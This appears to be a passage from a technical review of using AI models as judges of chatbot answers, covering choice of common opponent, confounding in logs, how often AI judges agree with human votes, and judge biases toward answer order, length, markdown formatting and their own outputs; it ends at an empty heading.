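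WildBench uses a simpler scoring rule. A model earns 1 point for a clear win, half a point for a slight win and nothing for a tie, and it loses the same amounts for clear and slight losses. To counter bias toward longer answers, Lin and colleagues turn a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. The correlation with human ratings over 14 models barely changed, from 0.973 without this adjustment to 0.976 with it. They average the points over three common opponents of different strength because they considered a single opponent too noisy.

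### The choice of common opponent

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of common opponent affects the ranking. They used a later version of Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and had five AI judges compare all 231 pairs among 22 models, for a total of more than 850,000 comparisons. They then took each model in turn as the common opponent, built a ranking from only the comparisons against it, and checked how well that ranking matched the one from all the pairs.

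With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best common opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength. The ranking based on it put about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst opponent was o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Weak models were also poor opponents. Across the five judges, changing from the best opponent to the worst lowered the correlation with the human ranking by between 0.18 and 0.31. Changing from the best judge to the worst, with all pairs compared, lowered it by 0.18. Researchers usually choose the judge much more carefully than the opponent, but these figures suggest that the opponent deserves similar care.

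If o3 beats two models on a prompt, the result gives little or no information about which of the two is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they receive different verdicts against the common opponent, counting slight and clear wins as different. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the opponent and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any opponent.

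This greatly affects how many prompts a test needs. Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs 617 informative prompts. That means about 1,010 total prompts with o3 Mini as the opponent, or about 1,370 with o3. The benchmark has 750, so it can't reliably separate models this close with either opponent.

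Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly when there are only two or three models, and otherwise comparing each model with a common opponent from the middle of the group. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to identify the least useful opponents. The choice also needs revisiting as new models come out. GPT-4-0314 ranked 17th of more than 50 models on Arena-Hard's 2024 leaderboard, which made it a reasonable common opponent then, but it would lose to nearly every model released since.

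Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran the same judges ten times on the same answers, with the randomness setting at zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed 4.9% of its verdicts on the original Arena-Hard, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13%. These changes mostly cancelled out in Gemini's ranking of ten models, but four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically reliable, mainly because the tests had too few prompts.

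Using a second judge made more difference than repeating the first. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner, for instance because one model was a newer generation of the other. Gemini confirmed the expected winner in every run for 12 pairs, but only 8 were confirmed by every judge that assessed them. Ayyagari therefore recommends using more than one judge and running each at least five times.

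### When the chatbots answered different prompts

A researcher can have an AI model mark each conversation in two chatbots' logs as a success or a failure, then compare the two success rates. The result can be badly wrong when the chatbots had different users and different prompts.

| Chatbot | Success on hard prompts | Success on easy prompts | Share of its prompts that are hard | Overall success |
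|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| B | 50% | 85% | 20% | 78% |

In this example, A is better on both hard and easy prompts, but its overall rate is 12 points lower because people mostly bring it hard problems, on which any chatbot would do worse. Statisticians call this confounding, because the difficulty of the prompts affects the result and also differs between the groups. A complete reversal like this one is known as Simpson's paradox. It could easily happen in practice, since people probably pay for a stronger chatbot because they have harder work for it. As with selective voting, more data would not help. A better judge would not help either, because every label in the example is already correct.

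If both chatbots are still available, the best solution is usually to have B answer A's prompts and return to pairwise comparison. This doesn't work when the label depends on the user's reaction, because the user reacted only to A's answer.

Stratification is one remedy in that case. The researcher groups the prompts by difficulty, calculates each chatbot's success rate within each group, and averages the rates using the same mix of easy and hard prompts for both chatbots. If half the prompts are hard, A scores 75% and B 67.5%. If 80% are hard, A scores 66% and B 57%. The size of A's lead depends on the mix, so the researcher should choose one that reflects the intended use.

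Matching pairs each of A's conversations with a similar one of B's and drops those that have no partner. If each log in the example holds 1,000 conversations, A has 800 hard and 200 easy ones, and B has 200 hard and 800 easy ones. At most 200 pairs of each kind are possible, so at least 1,200 of the 2,000 conversations go unused. Planning the data collection avoids this waste. Züfle and colleagues recorded 200 voice calls about booking or changing flights. Callers carried out each of 40 specific tasks with four AI systems and a human agent, so all five handled the same routes and dates.

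Both remedies, like the reweighting of votes, depend on what the log records. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers users whose unrecorded circumstances affect both which model they choose and how satisfied they are. An expert, for example, might choose the stronger model and also be harder to please. Two prompts can then look identical in the log even though their writers apply different standards.

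Random assignment removes this problem because chance, not the user, decides which model answers. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a version in which both models answer each prompt, and the service shows the user one of the answers at random and asks for a rating. The user reads only one answer, which helps when answers are long or the conversation has many turns. On average, both models get the same mix of prompts and people, so their mean ratings are comparable. The service also keeps the answer it didn't show, and the analysis can use it.

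A service cannot randomise conversations that have already happened. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* proposes combining a randomised experiment with newly generated answers from each model. These two sources are enough to estimate which model is better, and the ordinary logs only make the estimate more precise. The method assumes that a model's answer depends on the recorded prompt and context, not on who is asking. A chatbot that uses stored memory of a user's earlier conversations would break this assumption unless the log also includes that memory.

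## How often AI judges agree with human votes

An AI judge's verdict can replace a missing vote only if it usually matches the choice the person would have made. Researchers test this on battles where someone voted. They hide the vote, ask the judge to choose, and count the matches. Published agreement rates range from about 50% to 87%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers treat ties and which pairs they choose.

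### The 2023 figure of "over 80%"

The claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from two tests that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023. In the first, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions and cast about 3,000 votes. For the second, the researchers drew 3,000 votes from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order.

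| Votes | Compared with | All verdicts | Only verdicts that name a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first question | another person | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first question | GPT-4 | 66% | 85% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena | Claude | 53% | 84% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% |
| Either | random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The famous figure comes from the last column, which excludes every comparison where the judge or the person declared a tie. For GPT-4 on the Arena votes, that removes 1,122 of 3,066 comparisons, or 37%. The table implies that GPT-4 and the voter both declared a tie in only about a quarter of the excluded comparisons, and that in the rest one picked a winner while the other declared a tie.

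The last column also makes weak judges look better than they are. Claude and GPT-3.5 come within four points of GPT-4 there, but the filter keeps only about half of their comparisons, because their verdicts changed with the order of the answers much more often than GPT-4's did. An agreement rate on clear verdicts therefore means little unless the reader also knows how many verdicts were clear.

Many of the answer pairs in the study by Zheng and colleagues were also easy to judge, because the models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. Among clear verdicts, agreement rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Agreement is therefore likely to be nearer to 70% when two models are closely matched.

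Some of the mismatches may not have been GPT-4's mistakes. When a participant's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. Participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. These figures show that many of the votes were not firmly held, but they don't show that GPT-4 was right in a third of these cases, because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

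### Tests from 2026

More recent tests give lower figures. In the 500 data-analysis comparisons from Sun and colleagues, three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, MiMo V2.6 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5) matched 66% to 67% of the votes. The platform has no tie button, so both the user and the judge had to pick a winner, and random guessing would match about half the votes. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so the three judges' agreement rates are indistinguishable.

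The judges also differed from the users in similar ways. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges did so 56.7% of the time on average. The judges had a stronger preference than users for analyses in which the AI had run more tools and produced more files. In one comparison of survival analyses, the user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6, while all three judges chose the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of them explained that it handled incomplete follow-up data properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same, although the other report had better charts.

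In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these, and the users picked it in 40.5%. The judges decided which report was more correct, so the result can't establish that the users were wrong. But it suggests that a judge can disagree with a user's vote because it gives more weight to correctness, which many statisticians would approve of.

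*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 21 models judged 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Any two judges chose the same answer 74.0% of the time on average, but this measures only agreement among AI models. The judges matched the datasets' own labels 66.5% of the time, but some of those labels came from AI models or from benchmarks with set answers. The results for datasets of human preferences are more relevant here.

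| Human preferences | Pairs tested | Average of 21 judges | Best judge | Average after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, general | 1,000 | 60.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| Arena, expert prompts | 449 | 59.6% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| PPE-Human (also from LMArena) | 1,000 | 63.8% | 69.7% | 65.8% |
| MT-Bench | 783 | 62.1% | 73.6% | 78.5% |

The MT-Bench row shows the risk of comparing agreement rates across studies. GPT-4 scored 85% on MT-Bench votes in 2023, and most of the judges here are far newer. But Cao and colleagues asked for each overall verdict with the answers in only one order, so their count includes verdicts that would have flipped if the answers had been swapped. They dropped pairs that the person had called a tie, but gave a judge no credit when it failed to name a winner. They had also screened the pairs, using only those verdicts from one of the 21 judges that stayed the same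 when the answers were swapped, so the pairs are not a random sample of votes.

Larger judges did not do much better on the general Arena votes. Kimi-K3 matched 64.0% of the votes and Qwen3.5-27B matched 65.1%, although Kimi-K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Only the very small models were clearly worse, and the smallest matched 47%.

The last column of the table shows the results after Cao and colleagues weighted the judges' comparisons to reflect the voters' priorities. Each judge had compared the two answers on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity, warmth and level of detail. The researchers used part of each dataset to work out how much weight each quality should get to predict the human choices, and tested the weights on the rest. The weighting helped a great deal on MT-Bench but added only 3.4 points on the general Arena votes,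 even with 3,000 votes to learn from.

The AI judges agreed with each other far more often than with voters. If two judges each matched 60% of the votes and made their errors independently, they would agree with each other on only 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). They actually agreed on 74% of pairs across the whole collection, and they disagreed about as often on the general Arena pairs as on the rest. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore much weaker evidence of what a user would choose than it appears to be.

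This pattern may arise because the judges share preferences that most users don't have, or because the votes vary so much that no judge could predict them well. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often people agree with each other.

### How much agreement is possible

Suppose 90% of people would prefer the first of two answers. Two people picked at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random person 90% of the time, which is the most any judge can achieve against single votes. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

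This helps to interpret the 2023 result, in which GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of clear verdicts and people agreed with each other on 81%. The highest possible score depends on how human disagreement is spread over the pairs. If every pair split people about 89 to 11, people would agree with each other 81% of the time and the best possible judge would score 89%. If people were unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would also agree with each other 81% of the time, but the best possible judge would score only 81%. The limit was therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4 was already close to it on those pairs.

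Nobody can do the same calculation for ordinary arena votes, because each battle has only one voter. But if 65% were the most that any judge could achieve on the general Arena votes, two visitors shown the same battle would have to agree only 55% to 65% of the time. That is much lower than the 81% on MT-Bench, but it could be right for a public website where many of the models are now closely matched. Showing the same battles to several visitors would settle whether 65% is the limit.

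Comparing AI judges with people needs care even when several people have rated the same item. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three studies of AI judges in software engineering. People in those studies rated the readability of code, summaries of code, and the short messages that programmers attach to their changes. The statistical problem is the same for votes between chatbots, although these studies used ratings of single items.

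The usual method measures how well the judge agrees with the median of all the human ratings, and compares that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than any one person's rating. To assess people in nearly the same way as the judge, He and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared that person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

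For messages on which people disagreed, GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the median human rating when judging how well a message explained the reason for a change. A held-out person scored 0.57 against the median of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. People scored 0.40 against each other, but comparing GPT-4's 0.63 with that figure exaggerates its advantage because GPT-4 was scored against a median rather than against individuals.

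Selecting the items on which people disagree creates a second distortion. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo scored between 0.41 and 0.45 for judging whether a summary covered the content, while human agreement was close to zero. Human agreement was bound to be low because the summaries were selected for these same people's disagreement. When the researchers put a held-out person in the judge's place and selected the disputed summaries by how much the other two people disagreed, that person had about the same lead as GPT-4 Turbo.

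Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out person on every criterion, although one difference was small and another was statistically uncertain. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the older judges. On the criterion of explaining the reason for a change, the held-out person scored 0.78, the original GPT-4 judge 0.75, and the three newer models between 0.60 and 0.64. The newer models used prompts written for the older ones, which may have lowered their scores.

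When the task has a more definite answer, people agree more and judges come closer to them. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers as correct, partly correct or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801. Of the 54 AI judges, 27 reached the top tier, with kappas from roughly 0.76 to 0.81. The researchers called 23 of these "human-like" and the other four "super-consistent", because those four agreed with the annotators unusually well.

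These labels are more precise than the evidence supports, because they depend on how much agreement varied between annotators, and three annotators form only three pairs. A judge that sides with the majority would also look super-consistent, even without special ability. The high kappa is still informative about the task. The annotators had a reference answer, shared instructions and a pilot phase in which they had to reach 80% accuracy, whereas an arena voter has none of these. A judge that is excellent at marking answers against a key may therefore still be mediocre at predicting which of two responses a voter will prefer. The 67% agreement in the data-analysis battles probably corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34.

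### Whether votes are a steady yardstick

An agreement rate can also change because the voters change. Across 1.26 million votes, Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose over time even for unchanged models. Existing voters contributed to this rise. Among those the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Newcomers who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the language, difficulty and content of the prompts.

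At the pace that Chen and colleagues measured, the rate at which voters answer "both are bad" for the same pair of answers would rise by about 20 percentage points in a year. If an AI judge kept giving that answer at a constant rate, its agreement with voters would probably fall, although neither the judge nor the answers had changed. Many judge prompts don't include "both are bad", so "about equal" has to cover both good and bad pairs. In the Arena data, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third named no winner.

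Votes that name a winner are a steadier test, since the stronger model's share of them stayed flat in 2024, give or take about two points over the seven months. The share had fallen in the first months of the study, from May 2023, when there were few votes and they covered a small set of early models. The flat average could also hide opposite changes in different pairs, and the data end in August 2024. For now, a researcher comparing judges across periods would do best to use only these votes and to check that the pairs are equally difficult, because the kind of pair that still gets a winner may change as voters reject more pairs outright.

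The result also depends on who votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 models using conversations of at least three turns with 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

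Some differences in ranking between groups are inevitable when many models are closely matched and each group supplies only about 2,000 comparisons. But chance alone would not easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity, since the groups were of similar size. A judge that reproduces the choices of one website's visitors may therefore be less accurate for people who are older or younger than those visitors.

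The question voters are asked also matters. Petrova and colleagues found that people declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for the overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. If a judge's prompt tells it to weigh trustworthiness, there may be few clear human preferences to test it against.

### From single pairs to rankings

A judge that often gets single pairs wrong can still put the models in the right order, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Let w be the share of votes that model A wins against model B, and let a be the judge's agreement rate. Suppose that its errors are even-handed, meaning that it is equally likely to be wrong whichever model the voter preferred. The judge then picks A in two situations: the voter chose A and the judge matched, or the voter chose B and the judge did not match. A's win rate according to the judge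 is

aw + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If A truly wins 60% of the votes and the judge agrees with 75% of them, A appears to win 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40, or 55%. Subtracting one half from the formula and rearranging shows what happens to the lead:

apparent win rate − ½ = (2a − 1) × (w − ½)

Using the judge's labels multiplies every lead over 50% by 2a − 1. If a is above one half, this factor is positive, so A stays ahead of B, but the lead shrinks and takes more comparisons to detect. The table shows how many comparisons a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level.

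| Agreement rate | A 60% win rate appears as | Apparent lead in rating points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the votes themselves) | 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 75% | 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 67% | 53.4% | 24 | about 1,700 |
| 60% | 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |

AI verdicts are usually cheap enough that a researcher can collect nine or twenty-five times as many. But more verdicts cannot restore the size of the lead, so ratings based on a judge will make models look more alike than voters find them, unless the researcher corrects for this with a sample of votes.

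This may explain much of the weak match between the judges' leaderboards and the users' in the data-analysis study. With agreement of about 67%, leads shrink to roughly a third of their size. In the full set of votes that Sun and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 5 won 88.5% of its comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 78.6%. A judge that agreed this often and favoured neither model would turn these into about 63% and 60%. With only about 83 appearances per model, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so the three-point gap could easily disappear or reverse by chance. The study therefore shows that 500 comparisons are too few to rely on, but not whether these judges would produce a wrong ranking with enough data.

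In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 agreed with people on only about two-thirds of all verdicts, but the models' average win rates followed a similar pattern whether GPT-4 or people judged. Those models differed widely in quality, so the gaps between their win rates could shrink a lot without changing their order.

Assuming that a judge's errors are even-handed is a strong assumption. The most serious violation is a judge whose errors favour one model, which can reverse the models' order however many verdicts one collects. Judges can also exaggerate a lead. Suppose that on every prompt 60% of people prefer A's answer, perhaps because it is slightly clearer, and the judge always picks the clearer answer. The judge agrees with 60% of the votes, the highest rate possible on these pairs, but A appears to win every comparison. An even-handed judge with the same agreement rate would have given A 52%. A researcher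 cannot tell from the agreement rate alone which of these results is closer to the truth, so it helps to also compare the two models' win rates under the votes and under the judge.

### Conversations without votes

All of these tests use battles in which someone voted, but an AI judge is meant to label battles without votes. Using only voted battles already leaves out some close calls, and the tests tend to leave out more by discarding ties or not allowing them. Chen and colleagues list a related limitation, that their log covers only visitors who chose to vote.

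Suppose 36% of a service's battles carry a vote, and the judge matches 67% of those votes. The matches make up about 24% of all battles. The recorded votes are therefore compatible with an overall agreement anywhere from 24%, if the judge would have agreed with none of the non-voters, to 88%, if it would have agreed with all of them. Both extremes are implausible, but agreement could plausibly be moderately different for voters and non-voters. If the judge would have matched 55% of the non-voters' choices, its overall agreement would be 59%, and a researcher would need about three times as many comparisons as at 67% agreement.

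Testing the judge on more recorded votes would measure the 67% more precisely but would not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires choices from people who would normally have skipped the vote. Chang and colleagues collected compulsory votes of this kind, and two AI models could barely predict them. A log such as WildChat is even further from the tested conditions, because its users never compared two answers.

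## Experiments on what sways an AI judge

When two models are close, an AI judge that slightly favours one of them can reverse their order. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 45% of pairs. If the judge gets all of these right but also picks A in a tenth of the 55% that B won, A appears to win 45 + 5.5 = 50.5% of pairs. The order reverses even though the judge agrees with the voters on 94.5% of pairs. A judge that errs on 10% of pairs, regardless of which model won, agrees with the voters on only 90%, but it gives A 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 = 46%, which keeps B ahead.

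The closer the two models are, the less favouritism it takes to reverse them.

| A's true win rate | Share of A's lost pairs that brings A level |
|---|---|
| 40% | 16.7% |
| 45% | 9.1% |
| 47% | 5.7% |
| 49% | 2.0% |

To find the causes of such one-sided errors, researchers change one feature of a comparison, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdicts change.

### Order

A judge that looks only at content should pick the same winner when the two answers swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench pairs. They measured each judge's net lean, which is how far its share of verdicts for one position was from 50%. The lean was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test with the answers in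 the same order would not have exposed Qwen 3 8B's lean, because the model gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have affected the results.

An AI judge's position bias can also reverse with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on article summaries and found 329 pairs on which its verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second summary in 273 of them and the first in 27. A researcher therefore needs to measure the bias on the kind of answers the judge will label.

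A judge that favors neither position overall may still change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because it can favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. How often this happens depends mostly on how close the answers are in quality. Feng and colleagues gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from models of very different strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When a single model had written all six, the rates were 25% and 44%. Forbidding ties probably makes verdicts change more often. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

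Some of these reversals could be plain inconsistency rather than an effect of order. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give a way to tell. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, and the order has no influence, its two verdicts will differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. Gemma 2, an older open model from Google, reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so random inconsistency cannot be the whole explanation. A judge that ignored the content and chose the first answer 88% of the time would produce that rate.

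Human voters show no such lean. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from compar:IA that named a winner. Model A won 49.94% of them, and a lean of even half a point would have been obvious in that many votes. Individual people may still be inconsistent. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different graduate students, whose verdicts differed on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. These figures combine any effect of order with ordinary disagreement between two people, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for a single AI judge.

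### How well swapping works

Judging each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as ties cancels the judge's lean toward one position, but it also discards information. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders, which would count as a tie. When Claude Opus 4.6 did so, its explanation correctly identified the flaw in 92% of cases, according to another AI model that checked.

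Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested swapping with five judges. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, swapping raised agreement with human labels by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, swapping lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

The loss on LLMBar comes largely from the scoring, which counts every tie as an error because every pair has a winner. Ties do less harm in a ranking, where each counts as half a win for both sides, than in training data, where a tie doesn't show which answer to prefer.

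Better prompts can reduce the conflicts. With swapping alone, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. When Soumik also asked it to reason step by step and score five criteria, ties fell to 12.5%, and its agreement with people reached 69.5%, up from 58.0% with a plain prompt. On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning without swapping did best, raising the same model's score from 74.0% to 87.0%. Feng and colleagues got a smaller improvement by having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which cut inconsistent verdicts by 16.1%.

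### Length

To test whether AI judges prefer longer answers, Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. Another set of pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge should call the pairs in both sets ties. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge picked the longer or formatted version than the other one.

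| Judge | Lean to the padded answer | Lean to the markdown answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 | +76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 | +72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 | +40 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 | +68 |

Three judges favoured padding, one was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise version. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the two that did not favour padding were not just choosing the shorter answer.

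Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion using MT-Bench, finding almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (at most 0.010 across 21 judges). The two studies share several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favoured padded answers in Soumik's test. However, the MT-Bench answers differed in many ways besides length, and those other differences can mask a preference for padding. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising beyond their one prompt and measure. The padded pairs are the better test of whether extra words alone can win a verdict, although there were only 50 of them and a single AI model wrote the padding.

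Newer judges still tend to rate longer answers more highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers. After adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, they found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Longer medical answers may well be more complete, so this figure does not measure bias.

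Reward models can also be biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, using an AI model to write longer versions of the solutions. Four of the five picked the correct solution less often when it was the verbose one. For one model from AllenAI, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Correcting the model's internal representation of length raised the 56.2% to 75.5% and left the 81.2% almost unchanged. A blanket penalty for long answers would have made this model worse. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges differ in their preference for length, and that choosing a judge only by its agreement with people can hide these differences.

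### Formatting

Markdown swayed most of the judges in the table far more than padding did. Soumik placed each version first in some pairs and second in others, so order cannot explain the effect. Two people also judged 30 of the pairs, to check whether markdown simply made the answers easier to read. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Such a small sample makes the human figure rough, but only a large error would close the gap with the judges at the upper end. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the lean toward markdown only partly, from 76 to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

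The compar:IA votes come from a much larger sample of people. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the formatting of the two answers in 137,113 battles between 116 models, using only the text visible when the person voted. They added the formatting differences to a Bradley–Terry model, so each estimate also accounts for which models were competing.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning, per standard deviation |
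|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% |
| Lists | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) |

Bold text had the largest association with winning, at 19% higher odds. For two otherwise equal answers, that corresponds to a chance of about 54% instead of 50%. When the model also includes length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the estimate falls to 11.0% higher odds, or a chance of about 53%, because answers with a lot of bold text tend to be long. In that fuller model, variety of vocabulary had a stronger association than bold text, at 16.8%.

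These are only associations, because nobody showed voters the same answer with and without bold text. Bold text may have won votes by itself, or it may have appeared more often in better-organised answers. Better-rated models use more formatting, which fits both explanations.

That uncertainty also affects style corrections like the one in Arena-Hard. compar:IA applies one by default on its public leaderboard. On 27 July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The corrected order is fairer if formatting swayed voters regardless of content, but if formatting helped them understand the answer, the correction penalises models for writing clearly.

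Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. One, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests and covers 38 of the models. Its correlation with the raw compar:IA ranking was 0.717. Correcting the ranking for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and also correcting for length and language lowered it to 0.635. The correction for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, although each difference could be due to chance. Style control can change a ranking a great deal, but these comparisons give no evidence that it brings the ranking closer to the models' abilities.

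Researchers can test how formatting affects an AI judge, an experiment that is missing for voters. They can convert every answer to plain text before the judge sees it, as Soumik recommends, or have the judge assess a sample both with and without formatting to see how many verdicts change.

### Self-preference

An AI judge often ranks its own answers highly, but those answers may deserve it. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, and the other judges also ranked it first overall. The researchers therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave that same answer.

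| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from the other seven | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers near the top, while the other models put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle. The effect fell to about 0.6 places when the judges ranked whole conversations with a simulated patient. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study compares the AI judges only with one another and cannot show which was closest to doctors' opinions.

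Self-preference occurred even though the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria made no clear difference.

Awuni and colleagues found a milder version between related models. They used four families of older open models, and each judge assessed answers from another model in its family rather than its own. Each family received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three, averaging 6.7. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families is simpler but misleading. It made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

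A lift of 6.7 points would turn a true 45% into an apparent 51.7%. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, another ranking based on an AI judge.

A judge may favor answers from its own model family partly because their wording is familiar. The judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in an answer from its own family as to one in an answer from another family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They caution that this is a correlation, since something else may make an answer seem both predictable and good to the judge.

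A judge can also seem to prefer its own answers when a question is too hard for it. If it can't tell which answer is right, it may choose its own wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline that compares how often the judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference.

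### Panels of judges

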